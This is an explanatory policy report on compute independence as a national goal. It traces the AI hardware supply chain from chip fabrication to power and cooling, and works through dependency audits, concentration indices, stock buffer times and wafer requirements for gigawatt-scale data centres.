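# Compute independence as a national goal: the supply chain from chip fabrication to power and cooling

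## What compute independence means and how compute is produced

Compute independence is a state's ability to obtain, run and replace the computing power behind advanced AI without a foreign company or government being able to stop it. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. Planners measure it in accelerators, the packaged chips built for AI calculation, or in gigawatts of data-centre power. Independence is a matter of degree, and most countries have little of it. In 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters and China hosted 14 percent, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

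Compute independence is part of a wider debate about "AI sovereignty", which also covers data, models and rules. Governments now fund projects in pursuit of it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of these state-backed projects. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports that the index grew from one entry in January 2023 to 184, across 67 countries, by mid-2026. Four-fifths of the projects added in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres. Sponsors differ a good deal in what they expect to gain from this hardware.

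### Four goals under one name

The most demanding goal is self-sufficiency, which means making every input at home, from chipmaking machines to transformers. *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) judges this infeasible for almost any country. Even the United States is not self-sufficient, because it relies on chips and chipmaking equipment from overseas (CNAS, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*). *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) nonetheless classes the United States and China as "fully sovereign", while noting that one Dutch company has a monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines. These two statements are consistent only if "sovereign" means something weaker than self-sufficient.

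Assured supply from allies is a different goal, in which a country buys abroad but has some reason to expect the sellers to keep selling, such as a treaty, a long contract or mutual dependence. The buyer usually has to give something up in return. For example, the United Arab Emirates gets access to American compute by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China, according to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026).

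Compute independence also involves control over facilities on home soil, which location alone does not give. S&P Global notes that a server in Germany administered by an American company can fall under American legal process. Much depends on who runs the control plane, the software that manages the machines and decides what they do. Local ownership may not be enough either. International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026) cites King v. OVH, in which a European provider holding data in Europe still faced a Canadian demand to produce it. The host government's own legal claim can also be ineffective. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, stresses that turning a claim into control takes enforcement power, company cooperation and international agreements. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and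 Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), therefore ask how much compute is on a country's territory, what nationality its owners are, and whose accelerators it uses.

Continuity, the ability to keep running after supply is cut off, is the goal that a crisis would test. An accelerator keeps working after its maker stops selling, unless it needs a licence or remote service that the maker can withdraw. But hardware ages, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues use an estimate that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. A fleet with no new supply therefore slowly falls behind and then shrinks. The buffer time is how long production can continue on stocks and remaining supply. Operators can lengthen it by using older equipment for longer, as Meta did in 2026 when it was short of new servers and extended the planned life of some older data centres.

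A country can achieve some of these goals without the others. It might import every accelerator, run them with its own staff on its own grid, and keep a store of spares. It would then have no self-sufficiency, but it would have good local control and perhaps a few years of continuity. Another country that leased land to a foreign cloud company could report ten times as many accelerators and have neither local control nor continuity.

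### Why states want it, and why some analysts call it a mistake

The military case is the simplest. A state that trains and runs defence models at home keeps control of the models, the data and the security of the operation, and avoids the risk of losing access to rented foreign compute in a crisis. For many middle powers the worry is partly legal. Chatham House describes growing unease about relying on foreign cloud providers, especially American ones, which is pushing states towards domestic compute. The military motive calls for local control and continuity, but only for a limited set of workloads.

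Economic growth requires less independence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list the economic benefits as construction spending, jobs, tax revenue, and gains to local firms from fast access to plentiful compute. A foreign-owned data centre can provide most of these. But the local benefit is smaller than the headline investment suggests, because computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost, and a country that imports its servers sends that money abroad.

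Freedom from pressure became a much more concrete concern on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 came back around the start of July, after Washington relaxed the controls (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a workshop memo from Stanford FSI, records that the reaction abroad centred on an American "kill switch".

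The order applied to models, not chips. A country with a million accelerators of its own would still have lost access to Fable 5 the same evening, but it could have switched to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and run it indefinitely. Domestic compute gives a country this fallback, but not access to the best foreign model. Supply from an ally also helps little when that ally is applying the pressure.

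Many analysts share these worries but think controlling the whole chain is the wrong aim. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty*, an essay first published in Foreign Policy, argues that a country should try to become indispensable at one point in the chain. Its example is the Netherlands, which is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, though the country neither designs leading chips nor trains leading AI models. Song and colleagues also call full self-sufficiency too expensive and too slow, and they define sovereignty as agency, the ability to choose well among dependencies.

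This argument is strong against self-sufficiency as a goal but a good deal weaker against continuity. ASML's position might deter a cut-off, but it would not keep a Dutch hospital's AI system running if one happened. Stanford FSI adds that a country may be able to use such leverage only once before its partners find other suppliers. Song and colleagues themselves want some domestic compute for health care, core administration and national security, so the disagreement is mostly about how much.

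### From a design to a running machine

A country's exposure depends on the steps required before an accelerator can do any work. For an accelerator in Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, a current product in 2026, Nvidia designs the chip in the United States and sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others, and its factories are called fabs.

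A fab starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on it, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm); coarser ones can use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The most advanced processes in volume production make up the leading edge, which in 2026 means those sold as "3 nm" and "2 nm". These are trade names that no longer match the size of any particular part of the chip. The fab then cuts the finished wafer into dies, each one a chip. The yield is the share of dies that work, so a wafer with 60 dies and a yield of 70 percent gives 42 good ones. Fabs do this work in clean rooms because dust ruins dies. A new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

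The dies described so far are logic dies, which do the calculating. They are of little use unless data reaches them quickly, so they are paired with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of ordinary working-memory dies stacked on top of one another and placed beside the logic. Other companies make HBM in other fabs. It uses three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory, so each expansion of HBM production takes capacity away from memory for phones and laptops.

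Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks into a single unit, the accelerator, with very dense connections between them. Nearly every major AI chip uses TSMC's version, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS).

Assemblers, many of them in Taiwan, mount accelerators in servers with general-purpose processors, more memory, storage and networking chips. The processors and networking chips also start as logic wafers. The servers go into racks in a data centre, where a fast network lets thousands of accelerators work as one machine. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity by December 2025. That is roughly 2 kilowatts a chip.

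The electricity comes from the grid, through transformers that step the voltage down, or from generators on the site. A gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant. Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, which the building has to remove as fast as it is produced. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) explains that air alone can't remove the heat once a rack draws more than about 20 to 30 kilowatts. Ten to fifteen chips at 2 kilowatts each reach that limit, which is why data centres are moving to liquid cooling. Cooling and power delivery use electricity too. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.2, a site needs 120 megawatts to run 100 megawatts of computing.

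| Stage | Leading companies | Main countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google | United States | CNAS |
| EUV lithography | ASML, with key parts from Zeiss and Trumpf | Netherlands, Germany | World Economic Forum |
| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC (about 90% of the most advanced chips in 2024), Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | CNAS, World Economic Forum |
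| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CNAS |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | CNAS |
| Servers and networking | Taiwanese assemblers; Broadcom for networking | Taiwan, United States | Phillips-Robins and colleagues, World Economic Forum |
| Data centres | Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | United States, China | Phillips-Robins and colleagues, CNAS |
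| Power and heat removal | GE Vernova (gas turbines) | United States; China for many transformer parts; cooling depends on local water and climate | Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Cruzes |

ASML's row is the clearest case of a single-source dependency, reliance on one company or country for an input that buyers cannot replace quickly.

### Why the scarcest stage sets output

The stages are complements: a working accelerator needs all of them, and extra logic dies cannot stand in for missing memory or missing power. If each stage's capacity is expressed as the number of accelerators it could support in a year, then

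output = min(logic dies, memory, packaging, servers, powered and cooled space).

If in one year a country can get logic dies for 1,000,000 accelerators, memory for 600,000, packaging for 800,000, servers for 950,000 and power for 900,000, it ends the year with 600,000 working accelerators. Doubling the supply of logic dies with a second fab would not increase that number. Increasing the memory supply by 50% would raise it to 800,000, where packaging becomes the limit.

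The limiting stage has moved several times. Packaging held back accelerator production in 2023, and power for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. CNAS found that by May 2026 the main constraint was chips, especially logic wafers and memory, and TSMC's chief executive did not expect supply to meet demand until 2027. The limiting stage moves partly because lead times, the gaps between ordering something and receiving it, differ so much between stages. The first phase at Abilene had power within thirteen months, far less time than a fab takes. The stages also affect one another, since a company that expects to run short of power orders fewer chips, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand.

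China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but it probably made only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025. Building more power stations would therefore not give it more compute from domestically made chips.

The rule is a short-run approximation. For several years, AI companies got more wafers by outbidding phone makers, and operators can keep old machines running or use more efficient models. These adjustments have limits, and CNAS says AI companies have almost no room left to gain wafers by outbidding.

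For independence, the rule applies to control as well as quantity. TSMC already makes 4 nm chips in Arizona, but *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief (Brackett, 2026), describes advanced packaging as a bottleneck to American domestic capability, and a foreign party can still block a die that has to go abroad for packaging. Scores that average across categories can hide this dependence. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) defines a country's sovereignty as a weighted sum of its data, compute, models and norms, so a high score for data can make up for a low one for compute. Within the compute chain, strength at one stage can't make up for a missing stage. If a state controls every stage except memory, its memory supplier can still stop its supply of new accelerators.

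## Mapping a country's dependencies

A government needs an audit to find the stages at which a foreign party could stop supply. The auditors list every input to compute, stage by stage, and trace each one to its suppliers and their suppliers. For each input, they record how concentrated the supply is, whether a substitute exists, how long a replacement would take to approve, how much stock there is, and who could order a cut-off. The completed entry below is for a fictional gas that a fictional country's fabs use to etch patterns into wafers.

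| Question | Answer for the invented gas |
|---|---|
| Who sells it? | Firm A 50%, firm B 30%, firm C 20% |
| Who supplies the sellers? | A and B both buy the raw compound from firm D; C makes its own |
| Would another gas work? | Not in fabs already set up for this one |
| How long would a new source take to approve? | 9 months |
| What are monthly use and stock? | 100 tonnes a month; 240 tonnes in store |
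| Who could order a cut-off? | The four firms, the governments of their home countries and plant sites, and any government whose technology they rely on |

### Listing and tracing the inputs

A national AI strategy is a poor starting point for listing a country's dependencies. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. They compare these with 117 policy and regulatory documents and find that policies tend to name end products and investments but miss materials, packaging and networking hardware. Even 137 elements is coarse for chipmaking, because a fab can need as many as 300 materials and more than 50 classes of equipment, according to Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021) in a study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body.

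Each entry should be narrow enough that the items in it can replace one another. "Logic chips" is too broad. The OECD paper *The chip landscape* puts China's capacity for older logic chips at 4.23 million wafers a month, the most of any country, against Taiwan's 2.48 million. For logic below 20 nm, Taiwan has 1.55 million and China 0.39 million. Fabs rarely switch between the two, and 96 percent of the 48 fabs that can make logic below 20 nm make no other type of chip. Even "below 20 nm" is too broad for an audit of accelerators, which need leading-edge manufacturing processes.

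Tracing inputs upstream quickly becomes a very large job. Intel claims 10,000 suppliers, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Chips Act 2.0 Finally Match Resources to Rhetoric?*, and those suppliers have suppliers of their own. A workable rule is to trace an input only if losing it would halt production, and to stop at anything sold by many firms in several countries.

Public records cover part of the supply chain. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract links between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. An auditor can use these links to trace a company's suppliers. But the search started from 36 large model providers, so coverage is probably thin among chemical makers several steps upstream. Public documents also omit private deals.

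Company filings can fill some of the gaps. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, used a language model to extract risks and opportunities from the public reports of five companies, including a gas supplier and a wafer maker. An independent check found 92.6 percent of the items valid. The automated ranking of risks agreed only moderately with the experts' ranking (average rank correlation 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the method seems better at finding dependencies than at ranking their importance.

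Governments can also ask suppliers directly, and may have to, since the OECD concludes that commercial datasets are not good enough for assessing dependencies. The European Commission has found that the EU relies heavily on voluntary information sharing outside crises and gets too little timely intelligence, according to Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem*. The proposed law would strengthen joint mapping by the Commission and member states, with requests for information where relevant, according to the European Parliament's summary of *Chips Act 2.0*. Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep their own sources secret, so a purely voluntary survey may not reach beyond the first tier of suppliers.

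### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the largest supplier's market share, but it ignores how the others divide the rest. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use, takes in every supplier:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one supplier's share, written as a fraction. For the invented gas, the index is 10,000 × (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 3,800. A market with one supplier has an index of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index, about 2.6 here. American agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

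Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the inputs behind AI, with values as of July 2026. The last column below shows how many equal-sized suppliers would produce each score.

| Input | Largest share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
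| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

These scores are minimums, because Akimitsu does not square the combined share of small suppliers that a source groups together. They also mix firms with countries, and that choice can change a score considerably. Three firms make HBM, and a score of 4,174 implies that the two smaller ones have roughly equal shares. SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, so counting by country gives South Korea about 78 percent of the market and raises the score to about 6,600. Counting countries is more useful to a state worried about an export ban, whereas a buyer concerned about a factory fire needs a count of plants and firms.

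A better-known but cruder test counts the points in the chip supply chain at which a single region held about 65 percent or more of global supply. Varas and colleagues found more than 50. A 2024 follow-up by Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, repeats the number as a 2021 finding, and it is best treated as historical. The total depends heavily on how finely Varas and colleagues divided the chain, since 38 of the points are types of chipmaking equipment. It also mixes two measures, using company headquarters for design, equipment and materials but plant location for manufacturing. The threshold is high enough to exclude a market split 60/40 between two countries, which scores 5,200 on the HHI.

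The OECD found that five economies (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) held 87 percent of the world's wafer capacity in September 2025, and that ten companies held around half. Its mapping covers only fabs, but the OECD plans to extend it to packaging, equipment and chemicals. Liu and Turobov cover far more of the chain, but they record which positions a country occupies rather than its share of each, which would be more informative.

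### Why market share misleads

C4F6 is a gas used to etch memory and some advanced logic chips. In 2019 Japan supplied 40 percent of it, Russia 25 percent and South Korea 23 percent, so it would not appear on a list of products for which one country holds a 65 percent share. Worldwide sales were only about $250 million. Yet Varas and colleagues estimated that a severe disruption at any one of the top three producers would cut supply by $60–100 million and could cost makers of flash memory $10–18 billion in revenue. A fab that has calibrated its process to C4F6 can't substitute another gas, and new production capacity would take two to three years to add.

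The price of an essential input is a poor guide to the harm a shortage would cause. Akimitsu uses the standard economic result that a small rise in an input's price raises the product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a gas makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by about 0.1 percent. The fab can easily afford the increase, but it can't make the chip without the gas.

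Ranking inputs by how much a country spends on them puts some of its most dangerous dependencies near the bottom. When Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, the trade was worth about $400 million a year, while the Korean chip exports that depended on it were worth $80 billion. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), American chipmakers get just over 5 percent of their equipment and materials from China, but China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires.

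Market shares can also hide a shared supplier. Firms A and B both depend on D for the raw compound, so if D stops, both stop, and 80 percent of the supply of the invented gas is lost. The HHI is 3,800 when measured by the firms' market shares, but 6,800 when measured by who makes the raw compound. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes the same problem further downstream, where several competing AI models may depend on one cloud provider or accelerator supplier.

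A supplier's share also doesn't show who can stop a sale. By March 2021, American export controls covered design software and chipmaking equipment that contained US technology. Varas and colleagues found that this effectively blocked the targeted Chinese companies from buying chips even from suppliers outside the United States. An audit that recorded only the seller's nationality would have missed the US government's power to block those sales.

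### How long stocks last

Suppose a country holds a stock S of some input, normally uses u a month, and still receives r a month after losing a source. Each month it draws u − r from the store, so after t months it has S − (u − r)t left. The stock runs out when that reaches zero:

buffer time = S / (u − r)

If D stops supplying, only C's 20 tonnes of the invented gas still arrive each month, so the buffer time is 240 / (100 − 20) = 3 months. An auditor who looked only at direct suppliers and planned for losing the largest would have reported 240 / (100 − 50) = 4.8 months. If the remaining supply covers normal use, the stock never runs out.

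The auditors need to compare this result with the time needed to replace the source, which is nine months here. The stock would run out after three months, so the fabs would run at 20 percent of normal for the other six and lose the equivalent of 4.8 months of output. Covering all nine months would take 9 × 80 = 720 tonnes, three times the existing stock. Approving another source in advance might be cheaper. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) recommends such prequalified second sources for the American chip industry, together with mineral reserves. The new source also needs spare capacity, because building a plant may take much longer than approval, as with C4F6.

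The formula assumes that use is steady, the stock does not degrade, and the fabs share it. A and B would probably have some raw compound in storage, which would make the supply last longer. Rationing would also extend it. If the fabs cut their use to 60 tonnes a month, the stock lasts 240 / (60 − 20) = 6 months, but they lose 40 percent of their output from the first day.

A full audit will list hundreds of dependencies, more than any ministry can act on at once. Salkić and colleagues describe how the EU's industrial alliance for chips groups the supply chain into 12 clusters and plots each risk by its estimated impact in euros and the resources needed to deal with it. For compute independence, it seems better to rank dependencies first by how much output would be lost between the buffer running out and a replacement arriving, because that doesn't depend on what the input costs.

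### Supplies and installed equipment

Buffer time in this form applies to things that production uses up, such as gases, chemicals and blank wafers, but not to equipment. If a foreign company stops selling lithography machines, a fab can keep making chips with the ones it has, but it immediately loses the ability to expand or move to a newer process.

Accelerators already in a data centre are also installed equipment, so they keep working after deliveries stop. If a fleet is evenly spread in age and each chip lasts five years, a fifth of the original fleet wears out each year. That is serious, but it leaves far more time to respond than losing the supply of an etching gas. An audit should therefore note for every item whether a cut-off would stop current output, expansion or upgrading. A country that wants only to keep its existing services running can accept many dependencies that would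 prevent another from catching up.

### Common errors

An audit that stops at first-tier suppliers identifies the sellers but shows little about where their products are made. The American chip industry buys 95 percent of its roughly $27 billion of equipment and materials a year from companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan. Only 68 percent comes from plants in those regions, according to an SIA study that Liang and Wang (2026) describe in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*. So at least 27 percent, or more than $7 billion a year, comes from those companies' production in other regions.

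Counting factories by location causes the opposite mistake because it ignores who owns them. The OECD found that foreign companies built most of the wafer capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Austria and Ireland. American companies had 56 percent of their capacity abroad at the end of 2022, according to Evertiq's *More than 50% of US-owned IC fab capacity exists overseas*. Liu and Turobov record links to countries by both headquarters and location. They find that companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while one position is located there. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while four are located in the country. They stress that neither link alone establishes government control. Some companies are hard to assign to one country. STMicroelectronics, for example, is incorporated in the Netherlands, has its legal headquarters in Switzerland, and has fabs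 in Singapore, France and Italy.

Maintenance is easy to miss because a machine appears in the accounts as a single purchase. Most chipmaking tools contain hundreds of subsystems, such as lasers, optics and control chips, and the fab needs replacements for those that wear out. The buffer formula applies to these parts. If a fab has 12 spare laser modules, uses two a month and can't get more, its spares will last six months. It can then take parts from idle machines, which reduces its capacity somewhat. If repairs also require the toolmaker's engineers or software, the fab may lose the use of a machine as soon as the toolmaker withdraws them, even if it still has all 12 spares.

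## Setting the size of the goal, from gigawatts to wafers

An audit identifies who could cut off a country's compute supply, but the government also has to decide how much compute it wants. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring sovereignty as the share of a nation's total compute that comes from sovereign sources. By that measure, a country whose only AI hardware was one domestically made rack would score 100 percent. Planners therefore also need an absolute target, and its size depends mostly on what the compute is for.

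### What different uses require

The smallest target is a system that runs existing models for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that this would cost a country starting with little tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They put a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion, or about $40 million a megawatt. At that rate, $50–300 million would buy roughly 1 to 8 megawatts, enough for perhaps 500 to 3,000 accelerators. A large military that used AI agents across intelligence, logistics and cyber defence would need more.

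Wide public use is harder to size, but one can estimate it from spending. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Anthropic would need about four more gigawatts to serve $60 billion of extra revenue, or one gigawatt for every $15 billion. At that rate, a country where 20 million people spent an average of $300 a year on AI services, or $6 billion in total, would need 0.4 gigawatts. This is a rough guide at best, because prices change quickly and one company's margins may not be typical.

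For training frontier models, the most capable of their day, the calculation starts from the number of operations in the training run:

accelerators = operations / (operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. Running at 40 percent of that peak for 90 days, one H100 completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the largest known run, for the Grok 4 model, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 160,000 H100s over the same period.

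Frontier developers have much more compute than a single training run requires. According to Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic each had 2 to 2.5 gigawatts in March 2026 and were heading for 5 or 6 by the end of the year. They use this compute to train models, run experiments and serve customers.

### How large existing sites are

Epoch AI compares sites in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak operations per second divided by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The unit does not account for differences in memory and networking. The figures below come from Epoch AI, with Horinger's taken from its *Huawei Horinger*.

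| Site | Country | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | United States | 1,100,000 | July 2026, projected |
| Prometheus (Meta) | United States | 760,000 | May 2026 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | United States | 690,000 | March 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | United States | 510,000 | May 2026 |
| Nusajaya (DayOne) | Malaysia | 280,000 | April 2026 |
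| Zhangbei (Alibaba) | China | 130,000 | January 2026 |
| Batam (Oracle) | Indonesia | 84,000 | May 2026 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | China | 81,000 | November 2026 |
| Sines (Nscale, for Microsoft) | Portugal | 32,000 | April 2026 |

The amount of compute a gigawatt can support depends on the chips. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Horinger, which uses Huawei's Ascend chips, needs 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent for its computing equipment alone. A country that switched to less efficient domestic accelerators would have to raise its power target to get the same compute.

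National plans are now reaching the scale of company sites. Woodward and Rogoyski list a framework for a five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates, a 2.2-gigawatt goal for Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN, and four or five European Union "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. But a planned site can look small by the time it opens. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months.

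### From one gigawatt to logic wafers

Suppose a site has a 1-gigawatt power supply and a PUE of 1.2, where PUE measures the overhead for cooling and power delivery. Suppose also that each accelerator draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, which is about the same as at Abilene.

accelerators = site power / (PUE × power per accelerator) = 1,000,000 kW / (1.2 × 2 kW) ≈ 417,000

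The result depends heavily on the power assumed per accelerator. Woodward and Rogoyski give 130–180 megawatts of grid supply for a 100,000-accelerator cluster, or 1.3–1.8 kilowatts per accelerator with overheads included, compared with 2.4 in this example. At their figures, a gigawatt would run 560,000 to 770,000 accelerators.

Suppose that each accelerator contains two logic dies of 814 square millimetres. This is close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres. Dies are rectangular and wafers are round, so a fab loses some around the edge. A standard approximation for a wafer of diameter d and radius r, with dies of area S, is:

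dies per wafer ≈ πr²/S − πd/√(2S)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. A 300-millimetre wafer holds 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63, complete dies. At a yield of 67 percent, about 42 of them work. The yield depends on the fab's defect rate and the size of the die. The site needs 833,000 working dies, or about 20,000 wafers.

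Patel's figure for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips is much higher, at 55,000 wafers at 3 nm and 6,000 at 5 nm. Much of the difference probably comes from chips other than accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists general-purpose processors, network switches and signal processors for optical links alongside accelerators in the move to 3 nm. Poor yield is unlikely to explain the gap, because yield would have to fall to 24 percent in this example. A planner who counted only accelerator dies might order less than half the wafers the site needs, so 55,000 is the safer number.

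Patel also estimates how many EUV lithography machines these wafers require. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, and with the 5 nm and memory wafers included, the wafers for a gigawatt site need about 2 million passes. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so the site's wafers would occupy about three and a half machines for a year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, compared with Patel's estimate of about $50 billion for the whole site.

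### Memory wafers

The same method works for memory. Suppose each accelerator has eight stacks of twelve memory dies, each die measures 120 square millimetres, and 60 percent of the dies end up in working stacks. The formula gives 528 dies per wafer, of which 317 are usable. The site's 417,000 accelerators need 40 million dies, or about 126,000 wafers.

Patel estimates that a gigawatt takes 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the type of working memory used in HBM. The servers' processors need ordinary DRAM too, which may account for some of the difference. By Patel's figures, a gigawatt takes about three times as many memory wafers as 3 nm logic wafers.

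### Why a national fab is hard to fill

A middle-sized country that wants to keep one gigawatt running and replaces its accelerators every five years needs chips for 200 megawatts a year. That takes 11,000 wafers at 3 nm, or about 900 a month.

Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* prices leading-edge fab capacity in blocks of 50,000 wafers a month, and the country in this example would use less than 2 percent of one block. The capital cost of a block has risen from roughly $16 billion for TSMC's 5 nm process to an estimated $28–30 billion for its newest processes. If the European gigafactories used Rubin-class accelerators at 2.4 kilowatts each, one block could make the 3 nm wafers for all of them in about five weeks. Even the roughly 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 would need fewer than two blocks if every site used Rubin chips.

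A block of 50,000 is a unit for comparing costs and does not prove that a smaller fab would fail. The relevant threshold is the minimum efficient scale, the output beyond which growth hardly lowers the cost per wafer. For flash memory, The Memory Guy's *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?* gives a cost curve from IC Knowledge, which models chipmaking costs. The cost per wafer is 5 percent higher at 70,000 wafers a month than at 1,000,000, and 50 percent higher at 8,000. For DRAM, about 60,000 a month is an efficient volume. The Chip Insider attributes the popularity of fabs above 80,000 mainly to management reasons, such as having spare capacity when a machine fails, rather than simple economies of scale. The threshold for memory therefore seems to be around 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month. Leading-edge logic uses different equipment and may have a different threshold, but 900 wafers a month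 would have to be far below it.

A small fab still needs at least one of every type of machine, so its cost does not shrink in proportion to its output. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) estimates that an advanced fab costs $10–20 billion. If the country built one for $10 billion and made only the 55,000 wafers it needed over five years, the capital cost alone would be about $180,000 a wafer. A full block that cost $29 billion would make 3 million wafers in that time, at a capital cost of under $10,000 each.

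A rich government might pay this premium for security, adding $2 billion a year to the roughly $8 billion the country would already be spending on computing equipment. But the $10 billion for the fab doesn't cover developing a leading-edge process, which costs about the same whether the fab makes 900 wafers a month or 50,000. The country would also have to repeat much of this spending to keep up with newer processes. The alternative is to build a larger fab and sell most of its output abroad, in competition with TSMC.

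The mismatch between national demand and fab size is somewhat smaller for memory. The same country would need 34,000 DRAM wafers a year, about 5 percent of an efficient fab's output. A programme adding a little over four gigawatts a year could use that fab's full output by itself.

### How algorithmic progress changes the target

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that the compute required for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. After t months, a model that once took C operations to train would take:

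C × 2^(−t/8)

Over three years, a plausible time for building a fab, this is a 23-fold reduction. But Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would mean a 125-fold increase over the same period. A government can therefore plan for less compute if it wants to reproduce today's models, but would need to plan for much more to match the leaders.

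Anthropic's figures raise doubts about how much more compute is needed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model. The total includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" models. Even so, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the company now recommends lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵ operations, because a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models.

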